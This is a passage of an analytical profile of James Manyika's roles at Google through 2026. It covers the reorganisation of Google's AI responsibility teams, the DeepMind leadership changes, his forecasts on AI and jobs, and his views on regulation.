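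It also gave him projects of his own to defend. When Casey Newton of Platformer asked him in May 2026 what made him optimistic, one of his examples was Google Research's flood forecasting. He said it covers 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live, with at least six days' notice. If the figures are right, this is a substantial public benefit. But an executive has a reason to think well of work he oversees, and Manyika had less of one when his job was mostly to explain what other people at Google had built.

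### Google Labs and the Technology & Society team

Manyika later took on Google Labs, which develops experimental AI products. He was overseeing it by April 2024, when Pichai's memo to employees, *Building for our AI future*, referred to Manyika's "role across Research and Tech & Society and Labs" as an existing arrangement. He probably took it on after a 2023 biography for the health conference HLTH was written. That biography describes him as overseeing Google Research and doesn't mention Labs, although a short biography might have left it out.

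UN Global Compact's undated biography, *James M. Manyika*, fits this. It uses his older title, without Labs, but says he oversees Labs. It also calls him co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which dates from late 2023. XPRIZE's *Dr. James Manyika*, apparently a later biography, says he also oversees Google's learning and sustainability teams and still reports to the chief executive.

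By 2026 Technology & Society was an organisation as well as part of a job title. Nikkei Business Special (2026), in a Japanese interview that Google sponsored, introduced Blaise Agüera y Arcas as Technology & Society's chief technology officer. The article describes the organisation as exploring how to bring AI and other advanced technology into society safely and ethically. Agüera y Arcas also runs a separate basic research team, Paradigms of Intelligence, and leads Project Suncatcher, a plan to put solar-powered data centres in orbit, so not all of his work should be counted as Technology & Society's.

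### Responsible AI leaves Google Research

Manyika oversaw Responsible AI research for about a year. In his April 2024 memo, Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central department where it was spending more on testing and evaluating AI.

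The same memo moved the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, including quantum computers; the foundations of machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society. Yossi Matias became the dedicated leader of Google Research, reporting to Manyika.

Pichai moved the responsibility teams so that they could find flaws while a model was still in training and ask the developers to fix them. A team in another division may see the model only when it is nearly finished. The drawback of the move is that the people checking a model answer to the same executive as the people trying to release it. In his memo, Pichai wrote that the changes would create clearer accountability, but he didn't say whether the responsibility teams could delay a release.

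Manyika's title still included "society", but he no longer ran the teams whose job was to make Google's main AI models safe. Laurie Richardson, the vice-president for Trust and Safety, signed the foreword to the company's AI responsibility report, Google (2026).

### The leadership changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google changed the leadership of its main AI lab. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and would oversee Gemini, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Dean left after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat.

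Axios's *Google's AI leadership shuffle* linked the changes to delayed models, departing researchers and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google did not attribute the changes to delays, and a spokesperson said Dean's departure was unconnected to Hassabis's new role.

Neither memo mentions Manyika, Google Research, Labs or Technology & Society. On 22 September, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) still included research and labs in Manyika's title. The changes therefore don't seem to have affected his units.

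These changes may have affected Manyika's work as an ambassador, though. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally" and would now concentrate on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hassabis said he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Google had hired Manyika partly to present its view of what AI would do to society, and Hassabis, a Nobel laureate with the title of chief scientist, now had much the same subject.

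### The planned move to global affairs

Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the story to the Journal's Erin Woo, who had reviewed the internal email announcing the change. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. The coverage doesn't include the number of team members who had come from Google Research in 2024.

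Staff objected to the move. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that they feared it would compromise the independence of their research, and that with less access to the Gemini developers they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some staff worried they might miss cybersecurity threats in new models.

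Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Darth Sahara (2026) reported more specific assurances on the Russian technology site iXBT from Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice-president who leads the team. She said that the team's work would not change, that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind, and that publishing research outside the company would remain important.

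Moving the safety testers from the lab that builds the models to global affairs would replace one conflict of interest with another. In the lab, they answer to someone with a release date to meet, which is a reasonable argument for taking them out. Banks separate risk managers from traders on similar grounds. But global affairs has the job of protecting Google in front of courts, regulators and legislators, and a study showing that a chatbot harms its users could be used against the company in front of all three. The new conflict may be worse for research that Google would find embarrassing to publish.

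It would also give up the closeness Pichai wanted in 2024. King's promise of access is meant to make up for that, and staff will be able to tell whether Google keeps it, though outsiders may not. The line between safety and policy was already blurred. Another Google DeepMind vice-president, Tom Lue, leads the legal and public policy teams as well as those for frontier AI safety and governance, according to Stanford's 2026 biography, *Tom Lue*.

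Google planned the move for early September 2026. No later report confirms that it happened. Google defended the plan in public and turned down requests to avoid it, so it probably went ahead.

The reports described the decision as part of Google's wider absorption of the lab. Three unnamed DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that the lab would lose some independence without its own chief executive. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Manyika was involved in the decision or that the team would return to him.

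### AI and jobs

Manyika kept the future-of-work part of his original mandate. The clearest example of his work on it in 2026 is the debate over AI and jobs, a question he had studied at MGI and now answered as a Google executive.

In his May interview with Platformer, Manyika argued that the automation of tasks had sped up a great deal, but that of whole occupations had not. He said that in 2017 a machine could reliably work on a task for a minute at most, while by 2026 machines could work on some tasks for more than four hours. He still put the share of occupations that could be almost fully automated at under 10 percent. Labour economists, he said, mostly disagree about whether that share will be closer to 2 or 3 percent in the next decade, or closer to 9 or 10.

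His explanation is that many tasks depend on each other. Suppose a consultant's report takes four hours of drafting and four hours of discussion with the client. If software eliminates the drafting time, each report still takes four hours. The consultant can produce twice as many reports, but further improvements to the drafting software won't raise that number.

But if clients want no more reports than before, the firm needs half as many consultants, even though no occupation has been fully automated. Manyika recognised that the result depends on demand. He thought people wanted far more software than programmers had been able to write, so cheaper programming could keep programmers employed, but he accepted that demand for some other kinds of work is limited.

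Newton challenged Manyika with two forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had said that all white-collar work would be automatable within 18 months, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted very high unemployment. Manyika replied, "let's take the bet." He said that some people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would be gone within two years, and that he would bet against anyone who made the same forecast now.

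He didn't name anyone who had made that prediction, and it differs from what Newton had just quoted. Suleyman's forecast, as Newton gave it, is about what machines will be able to do. Both men could be right, because Manyika is predicting what employers will do, and he expects that to take longer. He disagrees more directly with Amodei, whose forecast is about unemployment, which is a labour market outcome.

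Manyika could easily win the bet in a year that was disastrous for millions of people. At the end of the interview, Newton restated it as a prediction that AI would not automate away 10 percent of jobs in the next year, and Manyika agreed. In the United States, that would be around 16 million jobs. Manyika had earlier recalled that the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports, "was everything" for the workers concerned, though it affected only about 4 million.

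Manyika's evidence about the present is stronger. He said AI had so far produced neither the large productivity gains he hoped for nor the job losses others feared. He discussed a paper, "Canaries in the Coal Mine", which found sharp declines in entry-level hiring. He dated the declines to around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and well before most companies had adopted such tools, so he thought something else must have started them. He suggested monetary conditions and the after-effects of the pandemic, and allowed that a "tiny sliver" might be due to AI. The timing counts against AI as the original cause, but AI could still be a reason the declines continued. The timing also has little bearing on what more capable systems will do.

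Because Manyika worked for one of the companies that gained most from the AI boom, Newton also asked how he knew whether he was hearing the labour economist in his head or the Google executive. Manyika said he heard both, but "less the SVP". He then described a different conflict, between the AI researcher in him, who is excited by how fast the technology is moving, and the economist, who expects the economy to change more slowly.

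This answer is about expertise, though Newton had asked about money. Google benefits if people believe that AI will spare their jobs. Newton mentioned that 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and Manyika complained that people in AI were "scaring everybody" with talk of mass job loss. But Manyika had reached much the same view at MGI, before Google employed him. Suleyman and Amodei also work for companies that profit from AI, and they predict the opposite, so a financial interest in AI doesn't determine what someone forecasts. Newton disclosed that he has a connection to the dispute too, since his fiancé works at Anthropic.

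Manyika was more worried about what happens to workers who have to change jobs. He thought governments had done far too little for people who lost out to globalisation, and he favoured training, wage insurance and other support. These policies would be useful even if his forecast was wrong.

Manyika was no longer the only person at Google who spoke about AI's effect on jobs. In October, MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* (2026) reported an address by Fabien Curto Millet, the company's chief economist, on how AI is changing job roles and training. Manyika's own writing that autumn was about other topics. In *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (2026), he wrote that "the true measure of AI is who it helps". *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argued that AGI may arrive as a society of many AI agents that can do more together than any single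 model, and that people will have to learn how to govern it.

### Regulation and the risk of extinction

Soon after he took over Google Research, and shortly after Google's May 2023 developer conference, Manyika and hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. De Vynck reported this alongside Manyika's assurances that AI would bring great benefits and that Google was the right company to develop it. The two positions are compatible if careful companies can reduce the danger, but the statement's brevity left Manyika free to decide what being careful would involve.

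He also worked on international rules as co-chair of the UN advisory body, whose project was called "Governing AI for Humanity". When asked in May 2026 what the project had achieved, he told Platformer, "We haven't made much progress." Most countries had agreed on basic principles, such as respect for human rights, but putting them into practice was taking much longer. Members from poorer countries had insisted on listing "missed use" as a risk, meaning the harm done when people who could benefit from AI don't get it. Manyika's example was a place with no cancer specialist, where an imperfect AI system may be better than what patients have now.

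In a Bloomberg interview that autumn, he called AI too important not to regulate and said industry, government and society should share the work. Kanchwala (2026), in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*, quotes him saying "the dangers have always been real" and that people must take any existential risk seriously. His remarks on jobs in that article match the Platformer interview almost word for word, so they are not a new forecast.

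He also offered the principle that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." Taken literally, this would oblige a company to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind, which is a stronger commitment than "bold and responsible". But Manyika didn't say how to tell when safety work had fallen behind. Two months earlier, Pichai had told Google DeepMind's staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", and he and Kavukcuoglu, not Manyika, would decide whether to slow Gemini down.
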